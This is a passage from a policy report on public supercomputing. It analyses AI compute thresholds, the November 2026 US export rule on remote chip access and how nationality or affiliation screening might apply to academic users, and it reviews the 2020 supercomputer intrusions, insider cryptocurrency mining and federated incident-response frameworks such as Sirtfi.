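Public computing is now growing towards the sizes that the American thresholds were meant to cover. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for Argonne National Laboratory. The EU plans AI gigafactories, jointly funded by governments and companies, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Britain plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold. If Isambard-AI is the starting point, the expanded resource would be equivalent to about 109,000 of that machine's chips, probably spread over several machines.

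At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100-class chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. Solstice would be faster. *Thomson* uses a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and 100,000 of those would reach 10²⁶ in about 13 days. Those Blackwell chips would also have exceeded the revoked order's cluster threshold.

Public operators will still divide these machines among many projects, but a team with a tenth of a 100,000-chip H100-class machine would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in about a month and 10²⁶ in about ten. Training Apertus came close to that threshold only through an exceptional national effort, whereas an ordinary large award on such a machine would be enough to reach it. A university team could then become subject to duties that the EU designed for the biggest AI companies, including risk assessments,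 incident reports and cybersecurity for its model's weights.

Newer chips would also make any limit set in GPU hours outdated. A 10,000-hour award would provide 1.4 × 10²² FLOP on an H100 but 3.2 × 10²² on the chip in *Thomson*'s calculation. An allocator that flagged projects above a fixed number of hours would have to lower that number with each generation of hardware.

Regulators may raise the thresholds before many academic teams reach them. Erben and colleagues recommend setting thresholds that identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and report that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the EU followed that advice, even a university with a large share of a gigafactory might stay below the systemic-risk threshold. European allocators would need to ask applicants for the expected training FLOP of each model, including any earlier training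 on other machines, if the threshold stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP.

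## Export controls on remote access and screening by nationality

Export controls restrict which foreign organisations can obtain advanced chips, and since November 2026 they have also restricted who may use those chips remotely. An operator that wants to comply has to know who employs its researchers.

### How remote use escaped the export rules

For years, American export law mostly did not restrict remote computing. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The regulations control goods, software and technical knowledge, and a physicist abroad who runs a job on someone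 else's machine receives the results but not the machine. BIS applied similar reasoning to software on American servers, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This suited academic grids, whose members may work in dozens of countries, but it became a gap once the United States began restricting AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any entity headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, even if the chips are going to a different country, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms. The Malaysian branch of a Chinese company could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent the same ones from a nearby data centre.

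### What needs a licence now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the department collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

Under a new section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to certain foreign organisations. The rule covers organisations that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI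 chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China.

The licence requirement attaches to the chips, so the duty can fall on three different parties at different times.

| Situation | Who needs the licence |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a listed customer above the threshold | The supplier |
| A data centre that already has its chips starts to serve such a customer | The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer |
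| A data centre was serving such a customer before the rule appeared | The data centre, within 90 days if it wants to continue |

The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. A data centre that continues without a licence after that may "face future export restrictions", which could make it difficult for a supercomputing centre to buy its next machine. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but its summary includes no exemption for research.

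The rule still applies to chips bought as part of a European-built computer. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers American chips built into a foreign product, however small their share of the product's value.

The rule mainly affects systems outside the United States, such as Isambard-AI in Britain and Alps in Switzerland. It hardly affects the American machines that researchers reach through ACCESS, because a university that buys its chips domestically exports nothing, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country.

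Some public systems abroad also face export controls that apply regardless of who their users are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports; a public supercomputing centre in Singapore or Brazil would not qualify.

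### How much due diligence

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must find out whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries. A university operator will probably first encounter this when its supplier asks what the chips are for, which the supplier needs to establish before shipping them.

As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. A regulator can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids the facts. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls BIS's growing emphasis on this full definition the most important trend in enforcement. This matters for public systems because anyone who has read a research proposal that names a partner in Beijing can hardly claim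 ignorance.

A separate BIS rule from January 2026 covers sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access and list the intended remote users in named countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. BIS could attach similar conditions to licences under the new rule. A commercial cloud could produce such a list from its customer accounts, but a federated system would have to assemble one from project applications, invitations and university logins.

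### Converting the threshold into chips

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Multiplying by the bits offsets the speed a chip gains from working with shorter numbers. The calculation uses the number format that gives the highest result and excludes advertised speeds that depend on skipping zeros.

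For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

989.4 × 16 = about 15,830 TPP

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. At 15,830 TPP per H100, the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips total about 86 million TPP, about seven times the threshold.

Fewer chips are needed to pass the threshold if they are newer. The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, and 572 chips at that ceiling would pass the threshold. The Blackwell chip used in an earlier calculation has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 would be enough.

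TPP measures speed, whereas public systems award hours. Comparing the two requires assuming how quickly a project uses its award. The table makes this comparison for British awards on Isambard-AI.

| Award | Average number of chips if spread over a year | Share of the threshold | Time the award would last on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 10,000 GPU hours | 1 | 0.2% | 13 hours |
| Smallest open access award, 50,000 GPU hours | 6 | 0.8% | Nearly 3 days |
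| Largest open access award, 1.4 million GPU hours | 160 | 21% | 77 days |

None of these projects comes close to the threshold on average use. Even if the largest team used its whole award in three months, it would average about 640 chips. But a Gateway team could exceed the threshold for an afternoon if the scheduler let one project have that many chips at once. The rule's wording, "access to a significant volume of computing power", fits a peak better than an average, so a cautious operator would compare the threshold with the most chips a project can use at once.

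Training Apertus on Alps would have far exceeded the threshold by either measure. It used 2,048 to 4,096 chips for months, or about three to five times the limit. A wholly Swiss project of that size would raise no licence question, because the threshold applies only to computing for the listed organisations.

It is also unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power available to those organisations. BIS's description of the new section refers to computing power for "an entity", while its summary refers to "companies". Suppose ten Chinese institutes each had collaborators using 100 chips on the same European machine. Each institute would have access to about 1.6 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they would have 15.8 million.

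### Whether a university counts as a company

Much of the rule's language seems aimed at businesses. The summary and the passages on later changes of use and the 90-day period all refer to "companies headquartered in" the listed countries. A university or a state research institute isn't a company in the ordinary sense. If that word were decisive, an academic operator could serve researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing without a licence, while a commercial operator would need a licence to serve a Beijing start-up.

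Where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the licence requirement itself, it uses the broader word "entity". It also uses that word in § 744.23, an older control on chip exports, where it gives a Chinese cloud provider as an example. A university is clearly an entity, and it has a headquarters. BIS also calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which apply to entities. It would be odd to require a licence to sell chips to a Chinese university but let the university rent a thousand of them without one.

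The passage on due diligence supports the same reading, since it concerns ownership or control by "persons" in the listed countries. The export regulations define "person" to include government agencies and non-profit organisations, so an operator should assume that universities and state institutes count. The best argument against this applies to existing machines, because the passages about them mention only companies, but relying on that distinction is risky given the rule's stated purpose.

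The term "ultimate parent company" is hard to apply to public institutions. A Chinese state institute that opens a laboratory in Germany as a separate legal body may have a ministry or an academy as its parent. The safest reading is that the academy is the parent. A joint institute run by a British and a Chinese university is harder to classify, since each partner may hold half and neither is a parent in the usual sense.

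Individual researchers are easier to classify, in principle. The rule depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, so a Chinese citizen on the staff of the University of Bristol works for a British entity. Other American tests would classify the same person differently. The table compares the new rule with the dormant identity-check proposal of January 2024 and with the Department of Energy's checks, which depend on citizenship.

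| Researcher | Works for a listed entity under the new rule? | Foreign under the 2024 proposal? | Needs approval as a foreign national at an Energy Department laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen employed in Bristol | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese doctoral student at a university in Illinois | No | No | Yes |
| British citizen employed by a university in Shanghai | Yes, if universities count | Yes | Yes |
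| American citizen employed by a university in Shanghai | Yes, if universities count | No | No |

Nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether the new rule covers a user. Screening by nationality would flag the lecturer in Bristol, who is outside the rule's scope, and miss the American in Shanghai.

The rule is hard to apply to people with ties to more than one institution. It covers computing power provided "to or for" a listed entity, directly or indirectly. A visiting scholar in Bristol whose salary comes from Tsinghua may be using a British login to do work for Tsinghua. When a British professor and a colleague in Shanghai train a model together, someone has to decide whether all the computing hours are for the Chinese university, half of them, or only those the colleague used. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't explain how to divide them.

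### Whether federated supercomputers are linked

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describe these as sites whose network connections let them operate as one system, pooling resources, sharing work and keeping copies of the same data. A commercial cloud company that moves customers' work between buildings fits this description well. The table shows how well some academic arrangements fit it.

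| Arrangement | Shares computing resources | Balances workloads | Replicates data | Probably linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities that accept one another's logins through eduGAIN | No | No | No | No |
| Isambard-AI and Dawn, under one national programme | Through allocation only | No, a team applies for a particular machine | Not automatically | No |
| A team that carries a model from one site to another | No | No, the team decides | By copying files itself | No |
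| The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid | Yes | Yes, pilot jobs fetch work centrally | Yes, by design | Arguably yes |

A shared login is unlikely to link two supercomputers, because it gives a person access to both but each site keeps its own queue, storage and rules. Joint allocation brings them slightly closer, since one body decides how much time to grant on each. But people make those decisions once or twice a year, which is quite different from software moving jobs between sites every minute.

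The LHC grid comes much closer. Its collaborations treat many centres as one pool, send work wherever there is room and keep copies of data at several sites. Chinese institutes belong to the experiments, so some of the computing is for entities in a listed country. But grid jobs run mostly on ordinary processors, which the rule does not cover, and a Chinese institute would need access to hundreds of advanced GPUs at once to pass the threshold.

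Public programmes are also making their machines work together more closely. If a future European or British service automatically sent each job and its data to whichever national machine was free, it would begin to resemble a single system. Linking the machines would not in itself create a need for a licence, but operators would have to add up the computing a listed organisation could use across all their sites. That would be difficult if separate bodies allocated time on each machine.

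### What a login leaves out

To apply the rule, a site needs to know which organisation a researcher works for, where that organisation or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether anyone else will benefit from the computing. Sanctions laws can also make the researcher's name, location or country of residence relevant.

| Fact | Does a federated login carry it? | Where else a site might find it |
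|---|---|---|
| Home institution | Yes | Project application |
| Second employer or visiting appointment | No | CV, or the researcher's own declaration |
| Ultimate owner of a company | No | Company registers |
| Who pays for the researcher's post | No | Personnel records or grant documents |
| Nationality | Almost never | Passport, visa or personnel records |
| Current location | No | The connection's IP address, which a private network can disguise |
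| Date of birth, to separate people with the same name | Not normally | Identity document |

The user's home institution is the only fact that a login reliably carries, and it is also the fact a site most needs to apply the November rule. A login that comes directly from a Chinese university gives the site an obvious reason to check. However, a person can have a login from one institution while working mainly for another. A visiting scholar with a Bristol account looks the same as a permanent member of staff unless Bristol sends a more specific role, and even that role would not identify the scholar's main employer.

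Better identity proofing would not help much with screening by nationality, because an assurance value does not include nationality even when the university has seen the scholar's passport. Directory standards used by universities include a field for citizenship, but GÉANT's list of details that login services must release omits it.

A British start-up with a London address and British directors may still have a foreign investor with a controlling stake. An operator can start with Britain's public register, which names people who hold more than 25 percent of a company, but a chain of holding companies can lead to countries whose registers are not public.

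### How public systems screen today

Public systems rely heavily on what users state about themselves. ACCESS requires users to keep "current, valid and verifiable" information about their identity and affiliation in their profile and to accept the rules again every 12 months. They must also comply with export control law and check with their government, home organisation and computing site which regulations apply to them. The annual renewal gives users a chance to correct an outdated affiliation, but someone who wants to conceal an affiliation can accept the terms again without disclosing it.

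Sanctions lists allow a more objective check. The US government offers a free search that combines several lists, including the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and the Entity List, which names organisations that can receive American goods only under licence. A computer can compare thousands of users with these lists overnight. Matching by name alone produces many false hits, especially for common Chinese, Arabic or Russian names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet. To resolve a hit, staff typically need a date of birth or an address, which the login does not provide. Searching for the employer works better, since there are fewer universities than people and their names are more distinctive.

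The Department of Energy's laboratories screen users by nationality more extensively than the other large American providers. Under the department's Order 142.3B, a foreign national needs approval before using a laboratory's sites, information or technology, which can include remote access to a supercomputer. The laboratory collects details such as citizenship and employer and enters them in a central system. Depending on the country and the subject, counterintelligence staff may have to review the request, and nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism need more senior approval. The department's main competition for time on its largest machines accepts applicants from around the world, so an international team can win time on merit but may then have to wait while the laboratory clears each member individually.

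These checks take time and need dedicated staff, which national laboratories that do classified work elsewhere on campus already have. The checks may also affect more academics as the Department of Energy builds larger AI machines such as Solstice. Under NAIRR, a researcher might need only an affiliation with an American institution to use a university cluster, but a full foreign-national review to use a federal one.

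Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. The Foreign Office reviews each applicant's proposed research, so the scheme is closer to misuse screening than a nationality check alone would be. But it applies only to people who need immigration permission, so it does not cover a collaborator who logs in to Isambard-AI from abroad. UKRI may learn of such a collaborator through its questions about trusted research.

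In Switzerland, ETH Zurich, which runs the centre that houses Alps, published criteria in 2024 for screening job and study applicants. They include the applicant's country of origin, previous universities, source of funding and intended field. This combination is more informative than nationality alone, because a degree from a military university and a scholarship from the same government are better evidence of a person's obligations than a passport. The screening covers only applicants to ETH, so a researcher at another university who uses Alps through a joint project does not go through it.

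Japan has moved furthest towards screening people by their obligations rather than their nationality. Since May 2022, its economy ministry has treated sharing controlled technology with some residents of Japan as a kind of export. The policy covers people who work under the direction of a foreign government or organisation, or who get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government. These categories can include a Japanese citizen and exclude a Chinese citizen with an ordinary Japanese post. The main evidence is the person's own declaration. HPCI's staff card check would confirm a supercomputer user's Japanese employer but would not uncover a second contract abroad.

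### The security case and the objections

Supporters of screening can point to the close ties between some universities and armed forces. In 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, saying the university had used American parts to build supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive activities. In 2021 BIS added several of China's national supercomputing centres. If a government will not let these institutions buy advanced chips, it makes little sense to let them use the same chips through a collaborator's account. The stated aim of the November rule is to reduce the dangers of weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

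This case is strongest for large, sustained use by an institution with a known military role, and much weaker for an ordinary foreign member of a small academic project. A Gateway award provides little computing by industrial standards, and the programme expects publishable research in return. Someone who wants hundreds of GPUs for secret military work would probably find it easier to rent them from a commercial cloud through a shell company than to go through peer review.

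Publication also limits what screening can achieve. Apertus is openly available, so a researcher at any Chinese university can download the finished model without an account on Alps. Controlling access to the machine protects scarce computing power and delays independent training, but it does not stop published knowledge from leaving the country.

American policy has long protected that openness. A 1985 presidential directive stated that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible unless the government classifies it, and the export regulations exempt technology and software arising from research intended for publication. This exemption does not cover the chips used in the research, so university operators cannot rely on it for protection from the November rule. A Chinese institute's use of 800 H100s in Europe to train a climate model could still have needed a licence,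 even if the model was openly published.

Scientists also worry about how screening affects colleagues who have done nothing wrong. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022 and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. This suggests that researchers could see another nationality question as a threat. The figure doesn't measure the effect of checks on computer accounts, however, because most of that fear came from criminal investigations under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022.

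Discrimination law limits how operators can screen users by nationality. A 2008 Dutch regulation barred Iranians from certain nuclear-related courses and facilities unless the government granted an exemption. The country's Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the state had not justified singling out people by nationality. American employers have also faced discrimination claims for applying export rules too broadly. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a Justice Department case over export-compliance checks that required unnecessary documents from recruits who were not US citizens.

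In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. The act makes an exception for some nationality rules imposed by British law or ministers, but not for American export rules. Bristol would therefore have a weak defence if it refused every Chinese citizen to satisfy BIS. It could more easily defend asking all users for their employer and other appointments, since the November rule depends on those facts. That question might still affect Chinese researchers more than others, in which case the university would have to show that it was a proportionate way to meet a legitimate aim.

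## What intrusions and insider misuse show about shared trust

The best-documented incidents on academic supercomputers involved genuine accounts. Intruders had stolen some of these accounts, and the rightful owners used others for private gain. A check of the account holder's passport or employer would have found nothing wrong.

### The May 2020 intrusions

Researchers often start on a university cluster and gain accounts on regional and national machines as their work grows. Many connect with SSH keys instead of passwords, and any machine that holds their public key admits whoever has the private one. A passphrase can protect a copied private key. But Davenport (2026), who led the University of Bath's response to the intrusions, points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that the operator of a supercomputer cannot tell whether a user has set one.

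The intruders logged in with credentials stolen from real users and searched each machine for more keys and passwords, according to Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*. If a private key had no passphrase, they used it immediately to reach other machines. On most systems they also left a backdoor that gave them full control. An advisory from EGI's security team, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, described the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". The security company Cado linked the stolen credentials to universities in Canada, China and Poland, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*.

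The supercomputers accepted the keys directly, so no university had to confirm a false identity. A stolen key worked no matter how carefully the home institution protected its login page.

The table shows how long some of the affected systems were closed. It draws on Davenport's timeline, the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), and notices from the German centres HZDR (*Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*, 2020), LRZ (*Supercomputers offline across Europe*, 2020) and KIT (2020).

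| System | Closed | Reopened | First changes for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May | New passwords and keys, with both needed to log in |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | New university passwords for recent users |
| Four systems at HZDR, Dresden | 15 May | Planned for 22 May | Old keys removed |
| SuperMUC-NG at LRZ, near Munich | Mid-May | Planned for early June | New passwords and keys, daytime access only |
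| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June | No SSH keys until August |

Five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg also shut down, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. The Swiss centre CSCS cut off outside access, according to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks* reported that Taurus in Dresden and Hawk in Stuttgart were still offline more than two weeks after the first shutdowns. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) reported that the operators of the original Isambard, which predates Isambard-AI, took it offline and forced users to change their keys, although they found no evidence of a break-in.

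The break-ins had started months earlier. In a conference presentation of the Karlsruhe work, Buchmüller (2020) dated them between November 2019 and March 2020. *EGI-CSIRT Operational Security* (Brillault, 2020) listed a February incident involving tampered login software on academic systems, which may have been part of the same campaign. A site that kept logs for only 90 days, as grid policy then required, would have deleted its records of a November break-in before anyone looked for them.

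### How the warning travelled

The warning reached Edinburgh through Cray, the manufacturer of ARCHER. According to Davenport, the German research centre at Jülich told Cray's German branch, which told the British branch, which told Edinburgh. Simpson and colleagues confirm that the supplier raised the alarm after another site had warned it.

A manager at Bath forwarded an e-mail about ARCHER late on 11 May, but its subject line gave little sign of urgency. Within 24 hours, staff found that intruders had reached Bath's cluster through a user's account elsewhere. Staff took the cluster offline on the afternoon of 13 May, about 40 hours after the first e-mail. By then they had also discovered that the university's mail system was marking messages about the incident as spam. Davenport complains that the regional supercomputing centres kept information to themselves, which left universities without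 a link to one much worse off than Bath.

The break-in also endangered the rest of the university. Bath's cluster used the same passwords as the university's other services, so an intruder who captured one there could have tried it on a researcher's e-mail. The team made recent users of the cluster change their university passwords, but decided against a reset for all 25,000 people at the university, who were about to start online exams. Federated login through a browser reduces this danger because the computing site never receives the password.

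### What recovery cost and what changed

Most operators had to reinstall their machines or restore them to an earlier state, and users then had to replace their credentials. At ARCHER, self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, and Simpson and colleagues attribute the increase to the compulsory new passwords and keys. LRZ at first planned to admit users only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. so that staff could watch the system more closely.

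Karlsruhe first responded by banning SSH keys, which stopped researchers from running automated work. Within six weeks, its developers had added key management to bwIDM, the shared login system for universities in Baden-Württemberg. Users now register their keys there, and the supercomputer checks them against bwIDM at each login attempt. A key for ordinary use lasts six months and works only if the user has entered a one-time code within the past hour. A key for automated work needs no code, but an administrator must approve it. It lasts one month, works only from approved network addresses, and can run only one command.

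Buchmüller and colleagues chose a central fix because smaller universities often lacked the staff to build their own. The shared system could therefore protect researchers at those universities too. This is an advantage of federation over separate accounts, which the intruders had exploited along with loosely managed keys.

It is less clear whether prompt software updates would have stopped the intruders from taking full control. Davenport believes they used a flaw that nobody had yet published. Buchmüller reported that attack programs found on two systems appeared to be adapted from public examples aimed at older flaws. Both could be right, since the intruders may have used different flaws on different machines.

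The motive also remains uncertain. EGI's advisory said the attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but the University of Edinburgh told the press that this was not true of ARCHER, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Karlsruhe reported that most systems had no mining software. Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage. EGI (2020) found no evidence at the time that its federation's centres were affected.

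### Attacks and closures since then

Universities are still frequent targets. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) counted 25 confirmed cyberattacks on universities in German-speaking areas over 13 months, affecting at least 5 percent of all German universities. Only four involved ransomware. The study also traced a phishing campaign that had targeted mainly German universities for more than three years. These attacks did not necessarily reach the login services that supercomputers rely on, but a computing site that accepts logins from a hundred universities should expect a few of them to suffer a serious attack each year.

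Sites have also become quicker to close as a precaution. In May 2026, LRZ shut the login nodes of its AI systems for 16 hours because of a newly published security warning, according to LRZ's *AI Systems Resume Operations* (2026). LRZ's *Unscheduled Maintenance, 19 May 2026* (2026) records that it closed them again a week later, for 98 hours, because of further flaws. Staff ended all running jobs both times, although the logs contained no sign of the publicly known attacks. Heidelberg University's *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability* describes a similar closure. Researchers lose working time in these closures, but much less than the month Karlsruhe lost in 2020.

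### Researchers who mined cryptocurrency

The most fully documented insider case, described in the *Closeout Memorandum* from the NSF's Office of Inspector General, involved an authorised user of two NSF-funded supercomputing centres. One weekend, staff at one centre noticed unusual activity in the user's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and asked whether someone had stolen the account. The user replied that the activity was part of his research, but the centre found that he was mining bitcoin.

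The centre alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, and one of them found mining under the same account. Both centres froze the accounts of the user and his whole research group. His home institution then investigated and found that he had also mined another currency, Litecoin, on its own machines.

In March 2014, NSF OIG reported that the researcher had used more than $150,000 of computing to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. He said he had been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. He connected remotely and may have tried to hide the activity, in one case by going through a mirror site in Europe.

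The NSF ended the researcher's access to all the supercomputers it funded and suspended him from federal funding across the government. In NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014), investigators recommended a three-year ban but said they did not have enough evidence of criminal intent. He eventually agreed to an 18-month exclusion and 100 hours of community service, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018). By the time the government auctioned the bitcoins, they had risen so much in value that the NSF received almost $820,000, more than five times the cost of the computing.

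Others have done the same on a smaller scale. In February 2014, the Harvard Crimson reported that someone had mined dogecoin on Harvard's Odyssey cluster and permanently lost access to the university's research computing. In 2020, an Australian court sentenced an IT contractor who had mined cryptocurrency on machines belonging to CSIRO, the national science agency. According to the Australian Federal Police, he earned about A$9,400 from computing worth more than A$76,000. Project review could not have stopped him, because technical staff do not need an approved project to access the machines.

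### Would stronger KYC have helped?

These cases and the rules described earlier point to four ways in which shared trust can fail.

| Failure | Example | Would stronger KYC have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong person uses a real account | The 2020 intrusions | Hardly |
| An authorised person has an unapproved purpose | The NSF mining case | No, except in tracing and punishing the user |
| A home institution checks poorly or reports late | Slow warnings in 2020 | Yes for poor checks, no for late reports |
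| Access outlives employment | A former researcher whose key still works | Only with frequent rechecks |

The accounts stolen in the 2020 intrusions belonged to real researchers who were authorized to use the machines, so checking their passports would not have kept the intruders out. The Commerce proposal would require providers to record the network address and time of each access, which might help staff notice a login from an unexpected country. A second login factor would help much more. Commercial clouds have the same problem, since their customers also leave keys on badly protected machines.

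In the NSF case, the centres already knew who the user was, so they could freeze his accounts and notify his employer. More identity checks would have added little. Commercial providers charge for computing and public centres do not, which made the mining profitable for the researcher even though it used $150,000 of computing to produce $10,000 of bitcoin. Charging users would not deter every kind of misuse, because someone planning a serious attack may be willing to pay.

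Stronger KYC would help most when a university has accepted a false name or failed to check a visitor. A computing site that repeated the check, as Japan's HPCI does, could catch the mistake. But the site would still depend on the university to report a later break-in, and a yearly certificate of good procedures would come far too late to warn of one. The damage in 2020 occurred partly because computing centres were slow to warn one another, so a duty to report quickly would have to cover them as well as universities.

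Researchers can keep their access after their employment ends because several organisations have to act when someone leaves. Even if a university promises to update roles within 31 days, that period starts only when the personnel office records the departure. If a departed researcher connects with an SSH key that the supercomputer already holds, the site may not learn of the change even after the university has updated its records. Rechecking identity alone would not reveal the departure, because the researcher's name and passport are still valid, so the site also has to ask whether the university still employs them.

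Operators have several ways to limit the delay. Since 2020, Edinburgh has asked users of its account system to confirm their e-mail address and other details every year, partly to find accounts to close. A former employee could still keep access for almost a year. Karlsruhe's ordinary keys expire after six months, and Isambard-AI uses short-lived certificates that require a new university login. Shorter limits give departed users less time but interrupt legitimate work more often.

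### Sirtfi and the federations' baseline rules

The main remedy for slow reporting is Sirtfi, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity. An organisation that adopts it promises to publish a security contact, respond to requests for help, keep usable logs and be able to suspend accounts. The second version, published in 2022, also requires the organisation to notify others that appear to be involved in an incident. The federation adds a label to the organisation's public entry to show that it has adopted Sirtfi. Organisations assess their own compliance, as they do for identity assurance levels.

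eduGAIN (2025) measured adoption in October 2025. The table shows the share of identity providers in selected federations that listed a security contact and declared support for Sirtfi.

| Federation | Identity providers | Security contact | Sirtfi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURFconext, Netherlands | 193 | 100% | 100% |
| InCommon, United States | 580 | 100% | 99.0% |
| AAF, Australia | 39 | 100% | 97.4% |
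| Switch edu-ID, Switzerland | 62 | 54.8% | 35.5% |
| Haka, Finland | 40 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DFN-AAI, Germany | 370 | 98.1% | 15.7% |
| UK federation | 694 | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| CARSI, China | 655 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All of eduGAIN | 6,194 | 35.0% | 22.6% |

The American figure is high because InCommon made Sirtfi part of its Baseline Expectations, the minimum rules for every member. This also raises the global total. Without InCommon, only about 15 percent of identity providers and 7 percent of services worldwide would support Sirtfi.

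A university that has not declared support for Sirtfi may still handle incidents well. Few German identity providers have declared support, but nearly all list a security contact. The British figures are more worrying for sites such as Bristol, because MyAccessID's procedure relies on referring a suspicious login to the home institution, and only 61 of the 694 British identity providers list a security contact in eduGAIN. Bristol may know whom to call from its own agreements with universities, but a computing site abroad may not.

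### What the exercises found

GÉANT regularly sends a test message to the security contacts of national federations. In December 2020, 30 of 37 replied, most within about three hours. In later rounds, 38 of 47 and then 36 of 48 replied within five days. eduGAIN's incident response team, eduGAIN CSIRT (2024), reports that the 48 included only federations that supported Sirtfi, out of 79 in eduGAIN. Fewer than half of all the federations had therefore shown that somebody was reading their security mail.

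The response rate later fell to a record low of 59 percent, when 36 of 61 federations answered within seven days. GÉANT suggests that a simple arithmetic question it had added to the test may have discouraged people from responding. Even so, people who don't complete a test message might also mishandle a real one. The tests do not cover the thousands of universities below the federations.

InCommon goes further by having universities practise a response together. Ten organisations volunteered for its first exercise (InCommon, *SIRTFI Exercise WG End of 2022 Report*, 2022). The next year, participants had trouble finding the right contacts. Some addresses led to an outside company that ran the university's login service, and others to a mailing list that the security team was not on (InCommon, *SIRTFI Exercise WG End of 2023 Report*, 2023). Lewis (2024), in *InCommon Hosts Third Annual Cybersecurity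 Cooperation Exercise This Fall*, invited eduGAIN partners to join as well.

A conference session listed by GÉANT (2026) still reported gaps between login and security teams, and inconsistent handling of the markings that show how widely recipients may share a warning. Every InCommon member in these exercises had nominally met the baseline, so near-universal adoption has not guaranteed that a warning reaches the right person.

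Grid organisations found similar weaknesses in a security drill. *EGI OSG Security drill* (2020) reported that coordination was "everybody's job, which effectively means nobody's job". Poor links between grid security teams and their campus colleagues also kept investigators from getting logs. That was in March 2020, two months before supercomputing centres faced the same problem in real intrusions.

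### Suspending a user or a university

A stolen account that is blocked at one site may still work at others. EGI warns that such incidents can quickly reach centres in several countries. Its security team can therefore put a user on a central suspension list, which participating grid sites apply. bwIDM can also withdraw a key from every machine that checks keys with it. The NSF centres did not need such a system in the mining case, because staff contacted one another and each centre froze the accounts itself. This worked with a handful of centres that knew one another, but it would be slow across eduGAIN.

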